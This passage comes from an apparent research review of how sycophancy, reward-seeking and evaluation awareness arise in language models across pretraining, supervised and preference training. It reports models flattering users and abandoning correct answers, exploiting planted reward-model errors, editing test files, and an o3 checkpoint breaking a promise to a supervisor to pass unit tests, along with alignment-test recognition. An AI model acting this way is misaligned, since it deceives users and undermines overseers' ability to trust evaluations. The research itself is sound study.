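where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward model's score, β sets how hard training pushes toward reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the weight of each answer by a factor that grows with its score.

Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the answers into those that agree and those that correct it. Let p be the starting model's chance of agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of e^{βr} over agreeing answers and m₀ the average over corrections. The chance of agreeing changes by

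$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

so it rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, every correction scores 0, and β is 1. A model that agreed 30% of the time would then agree 54% of the time. A model that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. The factor p(1 − p) has the same effect here as in the selection equations for reasoning about reward.

When β is small, the condition reduces to comparing average scores. Under stronger optimization, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. If 90% of agreeing answers score −1 and 10% score 4, their average is −0.5, below the 0 for corrections. If a model initially agrees 30% of the time, training with β at 0.1 lowers that rate to about 29%. With β at 1, the rate rises to 71%, because training shifts probability toward the rare agreeing answers that score 4.

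The scores come from raters, and only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can bias them toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that this bias depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning such comparisons, so a majority for agreement isn't enough to produce it. Suppose raters prefer nine of ten agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth only 1% of the time, perhaps because it is dangerous. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth. The average over all ten is −0.09, so weak training on these choices makes the model correct people slightly more.

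The researchers then measured how often public reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake. For each prompt with a mistaken user, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling increased agreement as N grew, and on the rest it reduced agreement, as the theory predicts. Training with a reward model can therefore encourage honesty on most prompts and flattery on a large minority. The 30–40% figure depends on answers the model was told to write, and without those instructions it might rarely endorse the mistake.

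They also suspect that raters are more likely to reward agreement when judging answers to their own prompts, since a person who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own questions, fits this, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

Training with automated judges can also affect how often a model agrees inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had such judges score answers by rubrics built around 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that the researchers chose as likely to favor agreement. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often under rubrics that emphasized a value than under rubrics that played it down. Rubrics for randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

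The most public case of such amplification was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI blamed giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in later training. This fits the theory well, but it is a company's explanation of one update, not a controlled comparison.

Preference training can reinforce any feature of answers that correlates with high scores, even if the model doesn't represent a rater. A model could learn to favor bullet points this way, or to agree with users. Agreement is harder to recognize as a habit because the agreeing answer changes with the user. The assistants that praised an argument for one user and criticized it for another may have been seeking each user's approval, or they may have learned a fixed rule of matching whatever opinion the prompt contains.

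### Sycophancy before preference training

The raters' influence matters less if the model is already sycophantic before they begin. Early reports conflicted on whether base models are sycophantic. As Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models already agreed with a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues also found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and found that instruction tuning, which is supervised training on instructions and answers, increased it further. But the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's base models that year and found little or no sycophancy.

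Yao and colleagues think some of the conflict comes from measuring sycophancy by counting changed answers. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's suggestion 10%. Its own answer leads by log 8, or about 2.1. If the suggestion reduces this lead by 1.5, the model keeps its answer. A model that starts at 50% and 25% has a lead of only 0.7, so the same reduction flips its answer. Both models give the user's opinion equal weight, but only the second looks sycophantic when changed answers are counted.

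They measured both quantities in 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. When the claim came in the same prompt as the question, base models already ranked its sources much as the released models did. A professor influenced them more than a stranger who is usually wrong, for example. Across ten such comparisons, base and released models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor endorsing it. This looks more like text prediction based on clues in the prompt than an attempt to please.

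Giving way in conversation had a different origin, as it was already present after supervised training, before any preference training. The researchers let each model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In the Tülu 3 models, the habit was strongest after supervised training and preference training weakened it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage.

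Other measurements make base models look even less sycophantic. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer and a faked earlier reply. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B abandoned a correct answer for the planted one 11 times, and the chat version about 5,950 times. Three other families showed a similar contrast, but Qwen2.5's base model switched to the planted answer more often than its chat model. This may be because its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, though Gupta and colleagues could not test this. The contrast also conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models in four of the same families followed a suggestion in the prompt fairly often.

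Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models throughout training. In one test, a user argues against a correct answer. In another, a user states an opinion and asks for the model's. In the third, people seek personal advice.

| Sycophantic share of responses (%) | Base | After supervised training | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
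| Gives up a correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Gives up a correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Gives up a correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion: OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Shares the user's opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters in personal advice: SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
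| Flatters in personal advice: OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Flatters in personal advice: Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Including the cases where the score fell, the average change was an increase of only about 0.3 points. Most of the flattery in advice had appeared by the end of supervised training. The largest late increase, almost 12 points on opinions in OLMo 3, came from the outcome-based reinforcement learning that followed preference training.

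Base models scored high on the first test, although Yao and colleagues had found that base models mostly stand by their answers. The user's behavior probably explains the difference. In Yang and colleagues' test, the user gives reasons and citations for the wrong answer, and a text predictor may well follow them.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly each training example pointed along it. In all three model families, preferred answers pointed further toward agreement than rejected ones, so the preference data did push the models toward agreement. But the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples as preference examples, the two kinds scored similarly on average, and the four most sycophantic datasets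 in every family were supervised.

This weakens the case against raters less than it seems to, because stronger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the supervised data. Rater preferences learned by one company's model could therefore pass to another company's model through example conversations, and in the test they would look like an effect of supervised training. Comparing checkpoints of one model cannot rule this out.

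The average can also hide what preference training does to particular answers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. Each checkpoint read a short moral story, such as one about a person who puts peanuts in an allergic friend's cookies, followed by a verdict that the researchers had written in the assistant's name. The user then disagreed. In most families, models already gave way before any supervised or preference training. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra chance of reversing the verdict under pressure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 when developers added instruction-style text late in pretraining.

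Base models did little to predict which stories would make the released model yield. In models that had both supervised and preference training, the checkpoint after preference training predicted most of that pattern, while another model trained from the same base predicted far less. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the model's own checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error and the related model removed 19%. This result fits better with many particular habits, which each training recipe arranges differently, than with a single disposition to please that preference training strengthens. A single disposition might be expected to make models from the same base yield on more of the same stories.

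### Learning to yield from neutral answers

Preference training can also raise sycophancy when no evaluator has rewarded it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They asked factual questions that all their models answered correctly, then objected with short remarks such as "That's wrong! Try again." The share of correct answers that OLMo 3 7B gave up rose from 12% to 32% during DPO.

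In one half of the DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote all the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. The answers were not judged individually, because the larger model's were assumed to be better. However, the larger model gives way under pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time. Swapping the labels, so that the smaller model's answers counted as preferred, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

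DPO trains a model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. If one author wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, the model can do this by becoming more like the first author and less like the second, including in ways the answers never show. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on pairs of answers by different authors. The log ratio of the two authors' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

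A thorough search of the preference pairs found little ordinary sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and just 11 contained a factual correction by the user. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce the increase. Supervised training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase, so much of it came from the contrast with the rejected answers.

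The clearest recent rise in sycophancy during preference training came from data that appeared to mildly discourage it. The model picked up a trait of the author of its preferred answers, rather than learning to please a rater who liked agreement. The size of the effect also depends on how the data is made. The official DPO data for Tülu 3, which drew its answers from a wide pool of models, slightly lowered the rate of sycophancy, while data made by the two-author method more than doubled it.

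Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points for the same stage of OLMo 3. The user in their test was more persuasive, so the starting level was much higher, at 60.5%, which left less room to detect a growing tendency to give in to bare objections.

### Signs of a general disposition

A model with a disposition to please should give in to kinds of pressure that its training never covered, and removing the disposition should make it resist them. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained several open models to resist users who cited their own authority, while still following real evidence. The models also became less likely to adopt a wrong answer slipped into the prompt, by up to 17 percentage points, although their training had included no such prompts. This suggests that different forms of giving in have something in common. But the training also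 rewarded following the evidence, so the models may have learned to read evidence more carefully.

Models also respond to information about the person they are talking to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on questions written to tempt them into agreeing. Putting a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. An earlier conversation also increased it, even one with someone else, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly. A general habit of being agreeable in personal settings can explain the effect of a stranger's conversation, whereas adapting to the current user's tastes cannot.

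These experiments all vary the user, so they cannot show that a model would also adjust its output to suit a reward model, a test suite or an absent rater.

### Convincing evaluators and predicting them

Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF had made models more convincing to human evaluators without making them more correct. A model could become more convincing just by learning a persuasive style. Sharma and colleagues had already found that people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that confirms a mistake to one that corrects it, so training would reinforce such writing wherever it appeared. A model that understood its evaluators could also persuade them on purpose, but it would adapt its methods to evaluators with different weaknesses, which a model with only a persuasive style would not do.

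Language models can predict people's choices to some extent, and developers now routinely use them as judges. Lambert gives example instructions for comparing two answers on helpfulness, accuracy and depth while ignoring their length and order. The regression by Sharma and colleagues suggests that much of this prediction is easy, since GPT-4's labels for 23 simple features predicted crowdworkers' choices about as well as a purpose-built reward model did.

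It is unclear whether preference training gives a model the ability to predict raters' judgments. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) shows that the model a developer starts from strongly affects the quality of the resulting reward model. Scores on many standard benchmarks correlate with that quality at 0.8 or more, though few of the top models on the benchmarks are also among the best for reward modeling. The correlation suggests that general competence, which comes largely from pretraining, helps a model predict raters. But neither this study nor the use of models as judges isolates what preference training adds.

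A cleaner comparison would give a base model, the supervised checkpoint trained from it, and the final preference-trained model the same brief training in predicting raters' choices, then test all three on the same raters. If they predicted equally well, preference training would have taught the model at most to act on knowledge it already had.

### A model taught what its reward model likes

Marks and colleagues built a model that uses its knowledge of the evaluator. They continued pretraining Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented news articles, abstracts and company memos. These described 52 errors that a fictional Oxford study had supposedly found in reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor.

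The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those errors. They removed every example answer in which any of the other five could have applied. The trained model still exploited those five much more often than before. It had never received a reward for doing so, and it could have learned only from the documents that these answers would score well.

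Another test used preferences that the model had never read about. Its prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor some feature, such as unnecessary code blocks. The user then asked about a different article. The researchers measured how often the answer included the feature, and subtracted the rate when the article attributed the same kind of preference to others, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The trained model adopted the preferences attributed to reward models in particular.

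After reading the documents, but before any training to exploit the errors, the model scored near zero on the news test and exploited the planted errors about as rarely as the original Haiku. Knowing what reward models like did not lead it to act on that knowledge until the later training. When the researchers skipped the documents and kept the rest of the training, the tendency to serve reward models was much weaker, so the later training depended on that knowledge for its full effect. Denison and colleagues had hoped to see flattery grow into tampering with the reward, whereas here the researchers gave the model documents that stated the link between behavior and reward.

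Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. They held out 5 of the 51 errors from training, and the trained model exploited those too. Supervised training on high-reward answers alone generalized less well, as Blank and colleagues also found for yielding to objections. One internal feature was active when the model exploited quite different errors, such as by adding a country's population or recommending a film, and also when it processed the documents about reward models. The model may therefore have linked these habits through a shared representation of what reward models score highly.

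These experiments show that training can dispose a model to serve reward models, and that this disposition can extend beyond the rewarded examples, but they do not show that ordinary preference training has this effect. The researchers planted the beliefs, stated each error in writing, and then rewarded the model for exploiting dozens of them in a row. A real reward model's errors are mostly undocumented, and a model in training would have to infer them from small changes to its own parameters.

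The original Haiku, which had already gone through Anthropic's normal training, is the closest to an ordinary case here. It did not favor the newly announced tastes of reward models over those of mathematicians, which is evidence against a special disposition to serve reward models. The result is weaker evidence about whether the model tries to please in general, because the score subtracts the effect of everyone else's tastes, and a model that tried to please all of them equally would also score zero.

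## Telling the three apart in a trained model

The original Haiku's score near zero is consistent with a model that tries to please everyone equally or one that tries to please nobody. Watching the model work wouldn't show which it is, just as it couldn't distinguish the four models in the easy version of the working-days task. More varied training may not expose the difference either, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what each new grader rewards gets full reward on the new tasks too.

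Reading a model's reasoning helps somewhat but misses some cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* examined two checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The paper therefore measures reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behavior changes accordingly.

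### A preference stated in the prompt

The simplest way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt. The researchers asked for short Python functions and added a note about two parties with opposite tastes. For example, the grader might reward list comprehensions, which build a list in one line, while users prefer for-loops, which build it step by step. Both produce the same list, so there is little basis for choosing between them other than the parties' tastes. The researchers then swapped the tastes and measured how much the model's choices changed.

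The method worked when the researchers knew the right answer. Models instructed to put one party above all others followed that party. Without such an instruction, both o3 checkpoints leaned toward the grader, but the method could not show which leaned further, because the result changed with the grader's rival and the placement of the note. With the note in the user's message, the late checkpoint shifted 69 percentage points toward the grader and away from the user, and the early one shifted 56. When the grader's rival was OpenAI's leadership, the shifts were about equal, at 48 and 50 points. With the note in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint shifted more.

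One likely reason is that a model may treat the note as a trap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reasoned in one case, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" In another transcript, a model decided to side with users because graders would reward that choice. A reward-seeker that recognizes the test can give the same answer as a model that cares about users. GPT-5.5's results were also fragile. Adding a line of metadata that hinted at a "subtle bug" changed its two shifts toward the grader from 19 and 40 points to −9 and −5.

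The o3 checkpoints rarely recognized the test so openly. More often they reasoned at length about what the task might be checking, and the researchers couldn't tell which thought determined the answer. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would make its shifts smaller regardless of what it was aiming at.

A model may also doubt what it reads in a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested finetuning that makes models more willing to accept facts listed in their prompts. When challenged in conversation, the models still gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs instilled by training on documents.

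Approval-seeking can also interfere with such tests, because the person running them is an evaluator. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models that seem to fake good behavior may be acting out what researchers seem to expect. Finetuning on sycophantic examples made several models more aware of being evaluated but raised their misbehavior on other tests by less than five points. If so, a model could look like a reward-seeker in an experiment because it is seeking the experimenter's approval.

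The researchers rejected the prompt method partly because it did not show the rise in reward-seeking they expected between the two checkpoints. They concede that the results would be flat if reward-seeking had not risen or if suspicion of the test had hidden the rise, which weakens their case against the method. The prompt method also passed its check on models with a known aim, so passing such a check doesn't guarantee that a method can rank ordinary checkpoints.

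### Planting the belief with documents

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning, so that the prompt would contain no stated conflict to arouse suspicion. They chose four authorities, meaning parties whose preferences might govern what a model does:

- the grader, an automated OpenAI process that scores code during reinforcement learning;
- the worldwide community of developers who use language models to write code;
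- OpenAI's leadership, standing for the developer of the model;
- European Union law, in the form of invented rules on coding style, as a control that should matter little to a model writing Python.

They also chose three matters of coding style with no correct answer: list comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors and continue or stop at the first error.

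For each combination of authority and preference, the researchers wrote a description of a world in which that authority had that preference. A language model extracted facts from the description and turned them into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles, academic papers and question-and-answer threads. In one, a speaker at a company meeting said that OpenAI's chief executive regarded double quotes as a commitment. The researchers then finetuned the model under study on these documents.

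The documents described what the authorities rewarded, not how AI models behaved. The documents that Hu and colleagues used had presented Claude as a reward hacker, so a model could have changed by adopting that description of itself. Here the model had no such description to copy, so any change in its code had to come from how it used its new belief about what was rewarded.

In early trials, models could answer questions about the planted preferences but often ignored them when writing code. The researchers therefore left out two common parts of the method, a tag at the start of each document and a share of ordinary web text. Both normally keep a model from bringing up a planted fact where it isn't relevant, but the researchers wanted the models to recall the preferences more readily.

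### Why one planted belief is not enough

Suppose a model learns from the documents that the grader rewards list comprehensions, and it starts to write more of them. It may be seeking reward, or it may have concluded that users probably want comprehensions too and changed its style to help them. Højmark and colleagues call the second explanation belief transfer, because the model's belief about what one authority wants has changed its belief about what another wants.

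In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional European regulation that favored comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want the model's code to comply with European law, and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities all changed their behavior by about the same amount, whichever authority the documents described, so the measurement could not identify which authority each model was trying to please.

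The remedy was to plant two opposed beliefs at once. The researchers finetuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader G rewards a feature f, such as comprehensions, while a rival authority D prefers the opposite, ¬f. They finetuned a mirror-image copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged. Each copy read the same amount of text about each authority. If R is the share of a copy's answers that contain f, then

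$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Any existing tendency to use comprehensions raises both rates, so it largely cancels out.

The four models from the working-days example would behave differently under this test. The percentages below are invented for illustration, and users are the rival authority.

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader rewards them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader rewards loops | Gap |
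|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Approval-seeker, aiming to please users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Follows the developer's intent, which is to serve users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Predicts scores, ignores them | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move:

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R(G_f, D_{\neg f})}{1 - R(G_f, D_{\neg f})} - \ln\frac{R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}{1 - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}$$

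On the log-odds scale, a change from 50% to 60% is 0.41, while a change from 89% to 99% is 2.50. The reward-seeker in the table has a gap of 4.39. A rate of 100% would have infinite log-odds, so the researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every count. If 300 out of 300 answers contain the feature, they treat the rate as 301 out of 302, which has log-odds of 5.7.

### Models trained to please one authority

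A measurement like this could point to the grader regardless of the model's actual goal. To test for this, Højmark and colleagues built three model organisms from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They put the model in a workspace where users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership had incompatible preferences, instructed it to serve one of them, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then had a model rewrite the reasoning in those attempts to present pleasing the chosen authority as the model's own goal, and finetuned gpt-oss-120b on the result. The training did not involve the coding styles used in the later test.

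When the researchers asked the finished models directly whom they served, the grader-pleasing model named the grader 99% of the time, the leadership-pleasing model named the leadership 94%, and the user-pleasing model named users 82%. In new conflicts like those used in training, each model chose the option its own authority favored about 70% of the time.

The contrastive test recovered these aims on short Python tasks, where each of the three models had its largest gap in favor of the authority it had learned to please. When the grader's preferences conflicted with users', the grader-pleasing model's gap on comprehensions was 81 points in the grader's favor. On three harder sets of tasks, the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models still favored their own authorities, but the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader over users, by 0.1 to 0.5 in log-odds.

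The researchers attribute this to the model organism, not the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and had been trained to rank OpenAI's policies above users' wishes, so training it to please users had to work against both. The user-pleasing model was also the least thoroughly trained of the three by their own checks, and in preliminary work the grader's advantage shrank as they added more varied data. Compared with the original model, the user-pleasing one had moved toward users on all four sets of tasks. The explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the test identified the direction of training better than the model's final aim.

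The three models started out identical and received almost the same amount of training, yet they followed different authorities when planted preferences conflicted. A model can therefore learn to please one evaluator without learning to please them all. The training made this separation likely because each example forced a choice between authorities and rewarded following only one. Preference training seldom contains such choices, so it might not produce the same separation.

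### The grader's pull during o3's training

The researchers then tested four checkpoints of the o3 run, from early to late. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, with two mirror-image copies for every combination of the three styles and the six possible pairs of four authorities. They ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks and scored only the style of the code. Ten of the sets placed the coding inside a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, because the researchers thought ambiguous situations might make a model think harder about what was being graded.

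The average gap in the grader's favor rose over the run, whether the rival was users, the leadership or European law. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports a probability of essentially 100% that the average gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one for each pair that included the grader. The gaps between other authorities changed much less, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

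The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involves breaking a promise, but results were mixed on two other sets of tasks. On the set that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown was only 17%, so the advantage had more likely shrunk. On programming exercises in a realistic working environment, the probabilities ranged from 60% to 81%. The researchers do not know why the results were mixed. These tasks may prompt less reward-seeking, or the model may recall the planted preferences less often during them.

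Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to honesty. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Each then had to complete a coding task that required a particular editing tool, but to get the necessary permissions, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

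| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which a model suffered consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

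Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the 87% copy did. The belief that the grader rewards completion therefore barely changed its behavior, while the belief that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. The early checkpoint became more honest under both beliefs. The researchers suspect that the documents, which described similar dilemmas, made honesty and promises more prominent in general. This would affect both copies, so it does not by itself explain the difference between them.

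### Models trained to reward-hack

The o3 result shows a trend, but nobody knew beforehand how reward-seeking those checkpoints were. For a case where they had a clearer expectation, Højmark and colleagues used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, not Højmark's team, had trained both models with outcome-based reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and the models learned to change the test files instead of solving the problems.

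| Average gap in the grader's favor, comprehensions on short Python tasks | Original model | Reward hacker |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the models' particular tricks, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why the models' coding style followed the grader's supposed taste more closely. The increase was larger in the model that Redwood had judged, before seeing these results, to have picked up reward-seeking faster and to reason about it more openly. This agreement is mild support, since there were only two models. On the promise task, the results for Kimi K2.5 were weak and uncertain, partly because the model almost never caught errors in its code, whatever the documents had taught it.

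Comparing each hacker with its original model is also more informative than looking at the size of either model's gap alone. Documents about OpenAI's leadership may have little relevance to a Chinese company's model, but that should be equally true before and after reward-hacking training.

### Uneven recall

The test assumes that a model remembers the planted preferences while it writes code. When asked, all four o3 checkpoints could name the grader's preference almost every time, but while coding they mentioned the planted preferences much less often, and almost always only the grader's. The late checkpoint mentioned them more often than the early one. In the longest fifth of reasoning traces on the ten tasks with moral conflicts, the rate was about 11% for the late checkpoint and 1% for the early one.

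Some of the rise in the gap could therefore come from better recall at the moment of use. To test this, the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each pair that included the grader. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added tasks, and none on several, so the comparison uses few early examples.

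Uneven recall also makes belief transfer a possible explanation again, although the researchers do not draw this conclusion. Two opposed preferences rule out belief transfer only if the model recalls both. A model that recalls only the grader's preference for single quotes may treat it as a sign of good style or assume that users share it. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that graders reward single quotes, didn't mention the leadership's preference for double quotes, and used single quotes. A transcript from the promise task is better evidence of reward-seeking. There the checkpoint recalled that the leadership forbids breaking commitments, worked out that honest failure would not pass the unit tests, and broke its promise.

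A model may recall the rival's preference poorly because of what it aims at. After training on documents about both the leadership and European law, the leadership-pleasing model correctly named the law's preference only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained the same model on the documents about European law alone, it answered correctly every time. When they looked more closely at the first case, 18% of the model's answers recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's, with reasoning about what the leadership would want to hear. If a model best remembers the authority it serves, correcting for recall would remove part of what the researchers want to measure. Their data can't fully separate this effect from ordinary forgetting.

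### Side effects of the documents

Finetuning on documents also changes beliefs unrelated to what the documents teach. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that had already finished their later training, and the models began to treat unrelated fictional things as real. The probability that a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B gave to the existence of the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%. The model's preferences between pairs of items also became much less firm. Adding the tag that Højmark and colleagues had left out removed most of the confusion between real and fictional things, but it also weakened the behavior that the documents were meant to teach.

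Damage that affects both mirror-image copies equally should cancel out of the gap, but it could still make the gap too small if it blurs the model's aims. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Propensities Please* that further document training tended to erode reward-seeking in a gpt-oss-120b model that Redwood Research had trained to seek reward. They warn that finding no effect does not show that a tendency is absent. Similarly, after document training, Højmark and colleagues' gpt-oss-120b reward hacker edited test files no more often than the original model did, though it still found other ways to pass an impossible test more often (39% of cases against 16%).

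Jose and Stastny found that a model may state and defend a belief that it holds only superficially. Højmark and colleagues, however, need the belief to guide behavior only on the tasks they test. They searched about 80,000 samples for signs that a model suspected the planted information was false, and found one. The search could detect only doubts that the model wrote down, and more capable models may be harder to fool.

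Each reported rate also comes from a single finetuning run. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the final rates fell between 82% and 86%, a small spread compared with most of the gaps they report. But the five runs shared more than four-fifths of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

### Which of the three the gap measures

The gap measures reward-seeking only relative to one named rival at a time. It applies mainly to short coding tasks, where a model has had the most practice with graders. A model could follow the grader's preferences in code and the user's in conversation, and this test would detect only the behavior in code. The upward trend comes from one training run of one model family.

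A positive gap does not separate terminal from instrumental reward-seekers, because both write the same code while they believe a grader is watching. The honesty task cannot separate them either, because in both cases breaking the promise earned what the model believed was reward. Telling them apart would require a test where scoring well no longer serves the instrumental reward-seeker's further goal.

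The test only partly covers approval-seeking. It can show that a model sides with users over the grader, as the user-pleasing model did on short Python tasks. But the documents described the tastes of developers around the world, while approval-seeking concerns the evaluator at hand, who may want something else. And when the choice is harmless, as between two kinds of quotation mark, a model that flatters and a model that helps would both write what users prefer, as the table of invented rates shows. Separating them requires a preference that conflicts with the user's real interests, such as wanting to hear that a faulty function is correct.

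Rater modeling remains untested because the documents state what each authority wants, so the model never has to work it out from past judgments. The late o3 checkpoint's larger gap therefore cannot come simply from being better at guessing a grader's taste. But the gap also doesn't measure how well a model understands real graders, since a model with an excellent understanding would show no gap if it didn't act on it, and a poor predictor with a strong wish to score well could show a very large one. The recall questions don't measure this understanding either, because they test memory for a stated fact. To test rater modeling, researchers would have to withhold the preference and have the model forecast an unfamiliar grader's scores from past examples.

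## What outcome-based reinforcement learning added, and what it needed

In the contrastive test, later o3 checkpoints followed the grader more closely, but the test gives little information about how the model's reasoning changed. For *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI read o3's reasoning across part of its capabilities training, before OpenAI had given it any safety or alignment training.

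### Thinking about feedback that the task leaves out

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone grades, rewards or oversees its work when the task mentions none of this. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In one case, the instructions told o3 not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, but obeyed because someone could see if it had. Metagaming is broader than grader-reasoning because it includes reasoning about reviewers who set no reward.

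The researchers gave successive checkpoints a set of alignment evaluations, which are staged situations where a model could lie, cheat or underperform on purpose. The share of answers in which o3 wrote that it might be facing an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on such situations. On hard engineering tasks, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the wider sense, as judged by a model that read the reasoning, rose on both kinds of task.

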